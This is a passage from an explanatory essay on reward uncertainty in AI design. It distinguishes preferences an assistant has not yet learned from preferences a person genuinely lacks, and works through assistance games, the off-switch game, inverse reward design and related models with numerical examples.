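# Unknown and nonexistent human preferences in models of reward uncertainty

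## The difference between an unknown preference and no preference

Reward uncertainty is an approach to designing AI systems that do not know exactly what their users want. The designer assigns a probability to each goal the user might have, and the system revises those probabilities as it watches the user and asks questions. The best-known version is the assistance game, in which a human and a machine pursue one shared objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes that objective as "known to the human but, a priori, unknown to the robot".

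It is natural to assume that a person has preferences about coffee orders and travel plans, even if a machine doesn't know them yet. This is less obviously right for a question nobody has ever faced, such as whether to have one's memory altered so that it never fades. A person might have an answer that the machine has yet to learn, or might have no answer at all. The literature often uses the word "incomplete" for both situations. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) points out that in research on voting, a voter's preferences count as "incomplete" when the analyst has only partial data about them. In other economic models, the word means that a person really cannot decide.

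### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers also use the word for a disposition to choose something, or for simply liking it more. A person can be disposed to choose an option without ranking it higher. For example, someone who has never managed to rank two job offers may still sign one of the contracts if the deadline is tonight.

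A person is indifferent between two options A and B (written A ∼ B) when she ranks them exactly equal. Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, she either prefers one to the other (A ≻ B or B ≻ A) or is indifferent between them. Most applications take completeness for granted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006).

A utility function attaches a number to every option, so that preferred options get higher numbers and options of equal rank get the same one. A reward function does this piecemeal. It attaches a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s, and the utility of a whole course of events is the sum of the rewards along the way:

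U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

For a single decision with a single consequence the two amount to the same thing.

Both kinds of function imply completeness, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. They therefore cannot represent a preference gap, which is a pair of options that a person neither ranks nor holds equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find the options bad in such different ways that "worse" does not clearly apply to either.

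Giving two options the same utility does not work as a way to represent having no preference between them. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on incomplete preferences, shows why with a pizza example. A person prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" means equal utility, then mushroom equals anchovy and anchovy equals pepperoni, so mushroom equals pepperoni, which contradicts the person's preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

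In 1954, Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, discussed the difficulty of telling options a person values equally from options the person's preferences leave unranked. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recounts that he chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". Both equal and unranked options satisfy that relation in both directions, so it cannot distinguish them.

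### The small-improvement test

A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from a preference gap. Someone with a free Saturday cannot choose between a walk in the hills and an afternoon at a museum, and a friend offers to pay for coffee at the museum. If the two plans had been exactly equal, the person would now prefer the museum, because the museum with coffee is better than the museum without it, which was as good as the walk. Many people would be glad of the coffee and still be unable to choose. For them, the plans were not equal, and since they preferred neither, they have a preference gap.

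Philosophers usually discuss this using choices with higher stakes. In Ruth Chang's example, someone chooses between careers as a corporate lawyer and a philosopher, and adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary does not seem to settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the preference version of the idea back through Ronald de Sousa in 1974 and Duncan Luce in 1958 to a hint in Savage.

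The inference that the museum with coffee must beat the walk, because the museum without coffee was level with it, relies on transitivity, the principle that rankings carry over along a chain. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that we could reject transitivity instead of completeness. If we assume completeness, the stuck person must be indifferent between the original plans, and transitivity fails. Raleigh is right that the test can't by itself decide which principle to drop. But this helps someone building a reward model less than it may seem to, because a utility function needs both principles, so a person who really has this pattern of preferences has no utility function in either case.

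Another complication, which matters more in practice, is that people cannot perceive very small differences in value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models this with a limit of discernibility, σ. A person with an ordinary utility function cannot distinguish two options whose utilities differ by σ or less. Such a person can remain unable to choose after one option improves slightly, even though their preferences have no gap. In this model, an improvement worth more than 2σ always breaks the deadlock, because even if the improved option started a full σ behind, it now leads by more than σ. A deadlock that persists after much larger improvements needs another explanation.

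The other complication is ignorance, because someone who has a ranking but doesn't know what it is will also take the coffee and remain undecided. Donald Regan, whom Raleigh cites, held that a fully rational person in one of these hard cases should conclude only that she is uncertain how the options compare. So the test can rule out exact equality, but not a ranking that the person doesn't know.

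### Ana, Ben and two other people

Suppose two people, each with the help of an AI assistant, are deciding whether to keep their memory as it is (option o) or have permanent perfect memory (option x). We assign o a value of 0.

Ana has a definite value for x, which is either +10 or −8. Her assistant does not know which and assigns each a probability of one half.

Ben judges x by two standards. It scores +10 on one, such as how much of his life he would keep, and −8 on the other, such as how well he could get over grief and old quarrels. Nothing about Ben determines which standard counts. He also doesn't average them. A person who gave each standard half the weight would value x at +1, and would have an ordinary preference for it. Benavoli and colleagues represent people like Ben with two utility functions. In their worked example, the person prefers an option scoring 9.47 and 3.05 to one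 scoring 7.25 and 1.79, because both functions rate it higher. Compared with an option scoring 9.10 and 8.88, it scores higher on one function and lower on the other, and the person doesn't single out either option.

Suppose the assistant asks each of them about perfect memory and gets only a long pause. Ana may pause because she has never put her view into words, in which case one clear answer from her would end the assistant's uncertainty.

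The same pause could come from someone who does not know whether perfect memory would keep grief as sharp as on its first day. She would refuse x if it did and accept x if it did not. The assistant does not know either, and asking a neurologist could help more than asking her about her wishes. The pause could also come from someone who is indifferent and values x at exactly 0. Ben might know every relevant fact about memory and still pause.

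Some evidence suggests that missing facts do not explain all such hesitation. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022), people ranked monetary gambles, and about 40% of them expressed incomplete preferences, though not often. The pattern was similar for people with precise and imprecise beliefs, and it persisted when the uncertainty was objective. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore attribute it more to imprecise tastes than to imprecise beliefs. The result bears on whether the two kinds of hesitation are distinct, but monetary gambles are very different from rebuilding one's memory, so it is weak evidence of how common each kind would be here.

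Suppose next that x comes with a small bonus, worth 0.5 to everyone. This changes only the indifferent person's choice. They now take x, because it is worth +0.5 to them. Ana's ranking stays the same, since x is now worth +10.5 if it was worth +10, and −7.5 if it was worth −8. The person with the question for the neurologist still needs an answer. Ben now values x at +10.5 by one standard and −7.5 by the other, so his standards still disagree about whether to take it.

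A bonus above 8 would put x over zero on both standards, and Ben would then prefer it. A penalty above 10 would put x under zero on both. He has no ranking in the 18-unit range between those two points. For an indifferent person, that range is a single point, so any bonus or penalty, however small, would create a preference.

### Why novel states make gaps likelier

People mostly form rankings when they need them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes someone choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best, and so has no need to rank the other four. Nobody has had to choose between forgetting and never forgetting, so nobody has needed to rank x against o.

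A novel state can also split a single standard into two. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives two examples from AI. "Transparency" could mean giving clear explanations or faithful ones, and the difference hardly mattered until machines could produce clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how they reached their answers. "Consent" could mean explicit approval or a choice free of manipulation, and that difference hardly mattered until an assistant could cultivate the trust that makes people approve. Someone who valued transparency before the split may never have decided which of the two meanings she valued.

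Memory seems to work the same way. While everyone forgot things, remembering more meant doing better at work and knowing one's friends, and nobody remembered so much that they couldn't put anything behind them. Option x separates remembering more from these benefits, which leaves Ben with his two standards.

Spizzirri holds that new preference data cannot fix this, because people express the data in the old vocabulary. The examples don't quite establish that, since someone who sees the two senses of "transparency" side by side may realise that she had always meant the faithful kind. In that case she had a preference all along and has just discovered it. The Stanford entry distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness. It is uniquely resolvable when reflection or observation can fill it in exactly one way, which usually means that the person already had a complete ranking. It is multiply resolvable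 when she could extend her ranking to the uncovered cases in several ways and nothing yet determines which, and irresolvable when she cannot compare the options at all. Ben, as described, fits either of the last two.

People also lack facts about novel states. Nobody has lived with perfect memory, for example, so nobody can report what it is like. When a person hesitates over a novel state, a missing preference and a missing fact are therefore both more likely explanations than when someone hesitates over what to eat for breakfast.

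### Two readings of the same set

The set {+10, −8} describes both Ana and Ben, but it means something different for each. Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, call the two readings epistemic and ontic.

An epistemic set is a list of candidates, exactly one of which is right. If I know only a range of years for a president's birth date, the range describes my knowledge. The president has one birth date, and checking the records would narrow the range to a day. An ontic set is itself the fact being described. For example, the set of languages a person speaks may contain both English and French, and further research will not narrow it to one true language. Lecture slides from the BFA Society (2019), a learned society for the study of belief functions, illustrate both readings with the same pair of words. A person can speak English and French, while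 her nationality at birth, if the observer is unsure of it, is English or French.

Here, v is a single value and V is a set of values. Ana values x at either +10 or −8, so v ∈ {+10, −8}, and evidence can rule one out. For Ben, the set V = {+10, −8} fully describes how he values x, and it changes only if Ben changes.

Couso and Dubois note that Bayesians tend to replace an epistemic set with a probability distribution, as Ana's assistant does when it gives each number a probability of one half. Ben has no preference for such probabilities to describe, but an assistant could still assign them, and the arithmetic would work.

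Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, apply this distinction to preferences and find both readings in use among people who build decision aids. In some methods, a person is taken to prefer one option to another only if that preference holds in every model compatible with her answers so far. More answers can rule out some of these models, so any remaining incomparability may be temporary. Other methods combine several points of view that the person really holds, and can leave two options incomparable even after she has specified everything. Both kinds of method can use a unanimity rule, which gives the preferences the assistant can be sure of in Ana's case and the preferences Ben has in his.

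The choice of reading does not always matter. Schollmeyer (2019), in *A Short Note on the Equivalence of the Ontic and the Epistemic*, identifies a method of comparing interval-valued data that gives the same results under both. But Cailloux and Destercke show that a single observation can support different conclusions under each reading, and their point applies to perfect memory too. Suppose the assistant learns from a reliable report that its user does not prefer x to o. If the user is Ana, her value must be −8, and she prefers to keep her memory as it is. If the user is Ben, the report is true, but it does not imply that he ranks either option higher. Ben also does not prefer o to x, and an assistant that learned this and mistook him for someone like Ana would conclude that his value is +10.

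## How assistance games represent an unknown preference

An assistant built on an assistance game has to treat every user as someone like Ana. It can be unsure what value she puts on perfect memory, but it cannot represent someone like Ben, who puts no single value on it. This follows from the definition of the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

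Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer which reward function a person's behaviour would maximise. Using these methods to build assistants raises two problems. A robot that adopts the reward function it infers might try to get coffee for itself instead of for its owner. The methods also assume that the person is simply doing the task well, but a person teaching someone else to make coffee does better to slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is. In an assistance game, the machine's goal is to maximise the human's reward, and the human is a player who can choose to teach.

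### The game and its hidden parameter

The game has two players, a human and a machine. Its parts are:

- a set of states of the world, s
- two sets of actions, one for the human (h) and one for the machine (m)
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, θ
- a reward function R(s, h, m; θ), whose output is a single number that both players receive
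- a probability distribution P₀(s, θ) over starting states and reward parameters, which both players know
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, which stays the same until the game ends. Both players then see the state and each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward. The human's policy can depend on θ, while the machine's can depend only on what it has observed.

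For Ana, θ is the value she puts on perfect memory. Θ is the set {+10, −8}, and P₀ gives each number a probability of one half.

Since both players receive the same reward, the human gains by teaching the robot what she prefers. In one example from the 2016 paper, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human whose θ is 0.49 likes staples very slightly more, so two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one item of each kind is worth 1.00. But if the robot sees two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, whereas if it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

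Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that every such game has an optimal solution in which the players' actions depend only on the current state and the assistant's beliefs about θ. This makes the games easier to solve. It also means that the assistant can learn about a person's wishes only by changing the probabilities it assigns to values of θ.

### What one answer from Ana is worth

To learn from a choice, the assistant needs to know how likely each choice would be under each value of θ. The usual model is the Boltzmann choice rule, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

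P(choice) is proportional to exp(β × utility of the choice)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. When β is 0, they are equally likely to pick any option, and as β grows, they become almost certain to pick the best one.

Suppose the assistant asks Ana whether she would take perfect memory (x) or keep her memory as it is (o), and she eventually says x. Let β be 0.1, which makes her choices fairly unreliable. Option o has utility 0, and exp(0) = 1.

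If x is worth +10 to her, she picks it with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + 1) = 0.73.

If x is worth −8 to her, she picks it with probability exp(−0.8) / (exp(−0.8) + 1) = 0.31.

Bayes' rule combines these with the starting probabilities:

P(+10 | she picks x) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.31) = 0.70

The expected value of x for Ana rises from 1 to about 4.6. With β = 1, the same answer would have raised the probability of +10 above 0.999. With β = 0, it would have left the probability at one half, because a random answer carries no information.

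Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot in a simulated navigation task did best when it expected the human to choose well but not perfectly. A robot that expects perfect choices cannot distinguish a mild preference from a strong one when both lead to the same path.

### Why the assistant lets Ana decide

If Ana's assistant could learn nothing more, it would average the two values, get 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1, and act exactly as if it knew x was worth 1 to her. Its uncertainty affects what it does only when it can get more information before acting, for example from a person who can veto the action.

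Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, built a small model around this point. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. The last move is deferring. For Ana, the payoffs are:

| The assistant's move | If x is worth +10 | If x is worth −8 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
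| Give her perfect memory at once | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and let her decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because Ana allows x when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. This is 4 more than acting at once, because her veto removes a one-half chance of losing 8.

In general, let U be the value to the human of the proposed action, compared with doing nothing. The assistant is choosing between these two quantities:

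deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

deciding alone: max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to the human is never worth less than deciding alone, because the human picks the better option whatever U is, while the assistant would have to make one choice for all cases. Deferring is worth strictly more whenever the assistant assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

This depends heavily on the human. In each possible case, U has to be a single number, and she has to know whether it is above or below zero and act accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a key assumption that the human acts, "at least probabilistically, in accordance with a utility function". They also analyze a case without this assumption, in which the human allows the action with some fixed probability p, whatever U is. The assistant then learns nothing about U from her decision, and deferring is worth p ×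 E[U]. For Ana that is at most 1, so the assistant never does better by waiting.

Deferring can still be better than acting at once when Ana makes some errors. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.1, she allows x with probability 0.73 when it is good for her and 0.31 when it is bad. Deferring is then worth about 2.4, which is still more than acting at once. At β = 0.02 it is worth about 0.9, and the assistant would do slightly better to act without her. (In the off-switch paper, β is the amount of noise, so a larger β there means a less reliable human.) The paper's example of a human too unreliable to defer to is a toddler being taken to preschool by a self-driving car. The car has a clear task and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

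*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's best move depends on just five statistics. If a designer makes a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, the robot defers more but does less useful work.

### A reward function that left out lava

Sometimes the evidence about θ is a reward function that somebody wrote down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice, an imaginary engineer building a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought about. If it follows her reward function literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

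Their proposal is to treat the written reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. It applies the Boltzmann rule to the act of designing:

P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training)

Two candidates for Alice's true reward function are identical except that one gives lava −10 and the other gives it 0. Alice had in mind a training environment without lava, so whatever reward function she wrote, the resulting behaviour there would score the same under both candidates. The one she did write is therefore no evidence for either candidate over the other, and the robot remains exactly as unsure about lava as it was at the start. It becomes more confident about grass, because Alice's choices about grass affected how well the behaviour scored.

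A robot that maximises expected reward averages over the reward functions it considers possible, so being unsure about lava does not by itself keep it out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues therefore had the robot sample plausible reward functions and choose the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample. On grid maps where about 5% of the cells were lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The same was true in a harder version where the robot had no "lava" label and worked from raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when the readings were first processed by a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets.

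The method's inventors point out that a robot that avoids whatever it is unsure about will also avoid good things, such as a pot of gold. They expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be needed. They also note that the inference works badly unless the robot's starting beliefs include something close to the true reward function.

Lava was new to the robot, but Alice already had a clear preference about it. If asked whether the robot should drive into lava, she would have said no immediately. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up about choosing which questions to ask the designer, describes the true reward as one that the designer "knows implicitly". That description fits Alice's view of lava, so this is a case of an unknown preference.

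That description would be less fair if the robot had met a bed of rare moss and Alice had never settled how much damage to moss a faster journey could justify. The training environment contained no moss either, so the robot would be just as unsure about moss as about lava, and it would take the same detour. The detour might well be sensible. But the robot's uncertainty would look like uncertainty about Alice's answer when, if asked, Alice might turn out not to have one.

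### Where the mathematics assumes that a preference exists

An assistance game relies on the assumption in three places: one θ is drawn at random, the human's behaviour depends on that θ, and the players' success is measured by it. All three conditions hold for Ana, but none holds for Ben.

P₀ can spread its probability over as many values of θ as the designer likes, but the game begins by drawing exactly one of them. Anyone who assigns x a single value v switches from o to x at one exact bonus or penalty, whereas Ben has no ranking between the two across an 18-unit range. No choice of v reproduces that range, and adding more candidate values to Θ doesn't help, because each would still give him an exact switching point.

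A designer could put both of Ben's standards into θ. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that the reward parameters can be any information that encodes the goal, such as a set of tests that a computer program should pass. But R has to turn θ into a single number, so the designer would have to decide how much each standard counts, and nothing about Ben determines that. If R returned two numbers instead, "the largest expected reward" would no longer define a best policy, and the result would be a different kind of game.

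The second point is that the Boltzmann rule, which models behaviour, needs a single utility for x, and Ben has two. Suppose he has to answer by midnight and says x. The assistant will make the same calculation as before and raise the probability of +10 to 0.70. This is reasonable with Ana, because she would have been less likely to say x if her value had been −8. Ben's answer has no such connection to a value, because he had to say something.

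Even a description that predicted Ben's choices perfectly would not be enough here, because the game also uses θ to score outcomes. A defender could reply that the off-switch paper requires only that the human can be *described* as acting on a utility function, and that a utility of 0 for both options, or a very low β, might describe Ben's choices tolerably well. A later section discusses whether his choices could ever reveal that such a description is wrong.

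Hadfield-Menell and colleagues score a robot by its regret, which is the reward it would have collected if it had known the true θ, minus the reward it did collect. When Ana's assistant leaves her memory alone, its regret is 10 if x was worth +10 to her and 0 if x was worth −8. One of these values is correct, even if the assistant never finds out which. For Ben, the same decision has a regret of 10 by one standard and 0 by the other, and no further fact determines which is correct. The value of 5 for deferring relies on the same kind of scoring. The section on asking and deferring recalculates it for Ben and covers how *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) treats options that a human cannot compare.

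The 2016 paper on assistance games ends with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". That is a clear and attractive goal for Ana's assistant. The probabilities held by Ben's assistant may well converge on something if he keeps having to answer, even though there is no right purpose about x.

Dropping the assumption would require substantial changes, because the methods for solving these games rely on it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human has full information, including θ, to reduce the difficulty of solving the games by an exponential factor. It also relaxes the requirement that the human be rational. In some variants, the human doesn't know θ at first and learns it from experience, but the model still includes a θ for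 her to learn.

The assumption also appears outside assistance games. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies agents that optimise an imperfect substitute for what their designer wants. It assumes a true reward function that expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes and is unknown to the agent.

### Bigger games and faster inference

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. These had fewer than 20 possible goals, often simple ones such as collecting lemons on a small grid. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of the building game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a human build a house without having seen the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. θ specifies every block of the finished house, and each action earns a reward according to how much closer it brings the current structure to θ.

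A standard reinforcement learning algorithm built essentially none of the house. The paper's own algorithm trains a neural network to predict θ and the human's next actions, then searches ahead using those predictions. Working with a simulated human, it built about 27% of the house and saved the human 42 actions out of 200. With a more realistic simulated human, it built about 26% and saved around 65 out of 245. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built a wall one block too high and the human removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

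Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that learned by imitating a human expert and 4.0 for the expert.

This is strong evidence that a machine can infer a very complicated goal from a person's actions, but it isn't evidence about people who have no goal yet, because the researchers supplied one. When they recorded sessions to build their models of human players, they showed each player the target house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. In the study with real players, each participant built the same house five times in a row, the first time for practice. Someone playing Minecraft at home, by contrast, might start on the walls with no idea what kind of roof to build.

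*AssistanceZero* also sketches how the approach could train chatbots. Developers would collect task descriptions to serve as θ, then have one language model play a user with a given task while another judged whether the conversation had completed it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar set-up to study when an assistant should ask for clarification. A language model plays the user, with the user's intent, θ, in its prompt, and the assistant works with a deliberately inaccurate model of how that user behaves. This is a good test of whether the assistant can cope with users who express their intentions in unexpected ways, but all the simulated users have an intention.

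Another line of work makes the inference faster. In the example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks and have two left. Shape A needs both on the side, while shape B needs one on the side and one on top. The human wants A and puts a block on the side. An ordinary robot reasons that someone building A would certainly do this and someone building B would do it half the time, so it raises its probability of A from b to 2b / (1 + b). If b = 0.25, the new probability is 0.4, so the robot still considers B more likely, puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. The human cannot prevent this whenever b is below one third.

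The solution is a robot that expects the human to be communicating. A human who wants B loses nothing by putting the first block on top, and doing so avoids confusion with A. The robot therefore reads a block on the side as a clear sign of A. As the assumed reliability of the human increases, the robot's probability for A after this single move approaches 1, however low it started. The paper proves that this approach gives the best possible result in every game where the human can signal each goal unambiguously without giving anything up. Checking whether a game meets this condition and finding the solution take time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

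Here too the human knows which shape she wants. That assumption matters more when the robot infers her preference faster. If a player hadn't decided between the shapes and put a block on the side just to get started, the slower robot would remain unsure for another turn, but the faster one would be almost certain that she wanted A.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to relaxing the assumption, because it lets θ change. The game lasts T rounds, and each round t has its own preference, θ(t). The human sees θ(t) and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and then both receive a reward that depends on θ(t). Neither knows at the start how the other will behave, so they have to develop a way of communicating as they play.

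They give the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for this problem. The algorithms are compared with a fraction, 1 − 1/e or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Over T rounds, the total shortfall against that standard grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two players agree on a code in advance, the total grows only as about T^(1/2). Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is about a tenth without the code and a hundredth with it. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than 1 − 1/e unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

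A θ that changes over time doesn't describe someone like Ben. Suppose Ana valued perfect memory at +10 on Monday and −8 on Tuesday. Each day she would have a definite preference, act on it, and be better or worse off by it. An assistant that gave her what she wanted each day would have a perfect score. Ben's two standards apply to the same decision on the same day, and he has no clear preference at any moment. A θ that switched between his standards would wrongly assign him one.

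The guarantee also requires every preference in the sequence to be fixed before play begins, so that the assistant's actions can't affect what the human wants later. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the guarantee fails if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. In the smallest game their proof covers, with three possible preferences and two human actions, the shortfall is at least one sixth of T, so the average per round never falls below one sixth. This is a worst case, and real people don't change their minds in order to defeat their assistants, but it means the guarantee doesn't extend to preferences that form during the conversation. Even the adversary must pick exactly one θ for each round and show it to the human before she acts.

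## The view that there is always a preference to discover

Designers of assistance games know that people are often unsure what they want, but can still deny that anyone is like Ben. On this view, a person who hesitates over perfect memory has a ranking she hasn't worked out yet, much as she has a blood type even if no one has tested it.

### Which life a person would prefer

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped develop assistance games, made the case to general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell proposes that machines learn to predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer". He adds that these predictions will be uncertain and incomplete. "Incomplete" here describes what the machine knows, so the passage leaves open whether the preferences themselves have gaps.

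Russell's book includes a thought experiment in which someone watches two films of lives she might lead, each so detailed that watching it is like living that life. The only answers Russell provides for afterwards are that she prefers one of the lives or that she is indifferent.

Comparing whole lives makes the view more plausible. Ben's two standards, "how much of my life I would keep" and "how well I could get over things", seem impossible to weigh in the abstract. A film would show him still avoiding his brother twenty years after a quarrel, or sitting with a friend and recalling every word of a conversation from their schooldays. After seeing both lives, he might find that he plainly wants one of them. Some hesitation surely comes from thinking about the options in too little detail, and a person who hesitates for that reason does have something to discover.

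Russell also has an answer for people who are unsure of their own tastes. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020), the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, describes a customer at an ice-cream shop in Thailand that has only vanilla and durian left, at $2 each. Vanilla is worth $3 to the customer, for a net gain of $1. Durian is a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage, and this customer has never tried it. Russell and Norvig suppose that it is equally likely to be worth $100 to the customer or −$80, since a horrible taste might linger all afternoon. The expected net gain from durian is

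0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 − 2 = 8

so a customer who can't taste it first should order the durian.

If the shop does offer a taste, averaging in advance would miss the chance to learn from it. Russell and Norvig therefore add a true-or-false variable, LikesDurian, to the model. The utility function then contains no uncertainty, because it gives a definite number for each case. The customer is now uncertain about a fact, as they might be about tomorrow's weather. A reliable taste would raise the expected gain to $49.50, because the customer would order durian only after liking it and would otherwise order vanilla.

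A person's true reward function can be as hidden from her as it is from the machine, so her not knowing what she wants is no reason to give up the assumption that the function exists. This answers one simple objection to reward uncertainty.

But the durian example works because taste is all the customer wants from ice cream, so one spoonful settles the matter. A month of perfect memory might teach Ben exactly how it feels to hear his late mother's voice as clearly as on the day she spoke, and to have an old humiliation never fade. Even then, it might be neither true nor false that he likes perfect memory.

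### A person who learns by trying

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this kind of self-discovery formally. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in learning theory. A player faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and tries to collect as much as possible by balancing trying new machines against using the best one found so far.

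In the assistive version, a person and a robot play together. In each round the person asks for an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the person sees the reward. The robot never sees the rewards, so it can learn about them only from what the person asks for next. In one of the paper's examples, a person tries different ways to arrange a desk while a robot helps. The robot could suggest an arrangement that is better for her posture and that she would never have tried alone.

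Helping a person who already knows her preferences is comparatively easy, even if she sometimes makes mistakes. Chan and colleagues prove that if the robot pulls the arm she has requested most often, its expected total loss stays bounded however long the game lasts.

The same robot can fail badly with someone who is still learning. Suppose she always asks for the arm with the best record so far, and bad luck on an early try makes the better arm look worse. She keeps asking for the worse arm and the robot keeps supplying it, so she never gets the experience that would correct her mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that in some games the average loss per round therefore never shrinks to zero.

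A robot that knows the person is learning can avoid the trap. It makes her try every arm at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise pulls the one she has requested most. As long as she most often requests the arm with the best average so far, the average loss per round goes to zero.

People who learn well on their own are not always the easiest for a robot to help. Someone who stays with an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss will never settle on the best arm. But the arm she requests next reveals whether the last pull produced a reward, so a robot with a correct model of her strategy can do as well as if it saw the rewards itself. Across the simulated learners in the paper, the more their early requests revealed about the best arm, the less reward the learner and robot lost, with a correlation of −0.82.

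Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who chose among four arms over 50 rounds. One simulated person usually chose the arm with the best record but chose at random one time in ten. She collected 2.13 more points with a robot that modelled her learning correctly than she did alone, and 3.95 fewer than alone with a robot that assumed she already knew what she liked. In a separate test, a robot that made this assumption had a worse estimate of her rewards after watching five of her choices than before. Assuming the wrong style of learning also lowered her score, so a designer can't solve the problem just by allowing for learning in general. Chan and colleagues call for research on how real people learn about their preferences.

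Chan and colleagues describe their model as a step towards robots that help people who "haven't figured out what they want yet". That description fits cases like durian, where the person has a preference but hasn't discovered it. The game fixes each arm's average payout before the first round, and every pull produces a number drawn from around that average. Pulling an arm can't change its average, so the model excludes acquired tastes. With enough pulls, the learner can estimate an arm's average as closely as she likes. Ana could learn how much she values perfect memory this way if she could try it for a week at a time. Ben couldn't, because each trial week would have to produce a single number, and he has no way to combine his two standards into one.

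### What a person would want after reflection

Nobody can try *permanent* perfect memory and then give it up. If there is a preference about it to discover, that preference must exist without the experience that would reveal it. Philosophers and economists have an account of how this could be possible.

In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior" (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. The preferences they show may rest on false beliefs or careless thinking. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. The philosopher Peter Railton gives an example in "Moral Realism" (1986). Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make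 things worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. This is a fact about Lonnie now, even if he never finds out that he is dehydrated.

The account is attractive when applied to a novel state. Ben's preference about perfect memory is what a fully informed Ben, given time to reflect, would choose for the actual Ben. His silence when the assistant asks isn't evidence against such a preference, because he hasn't yet done the learning or thinking that would reveal it. The assistant can predict parts of the answer before Ben works it out, as a doctor could predict what Lonnie would want.

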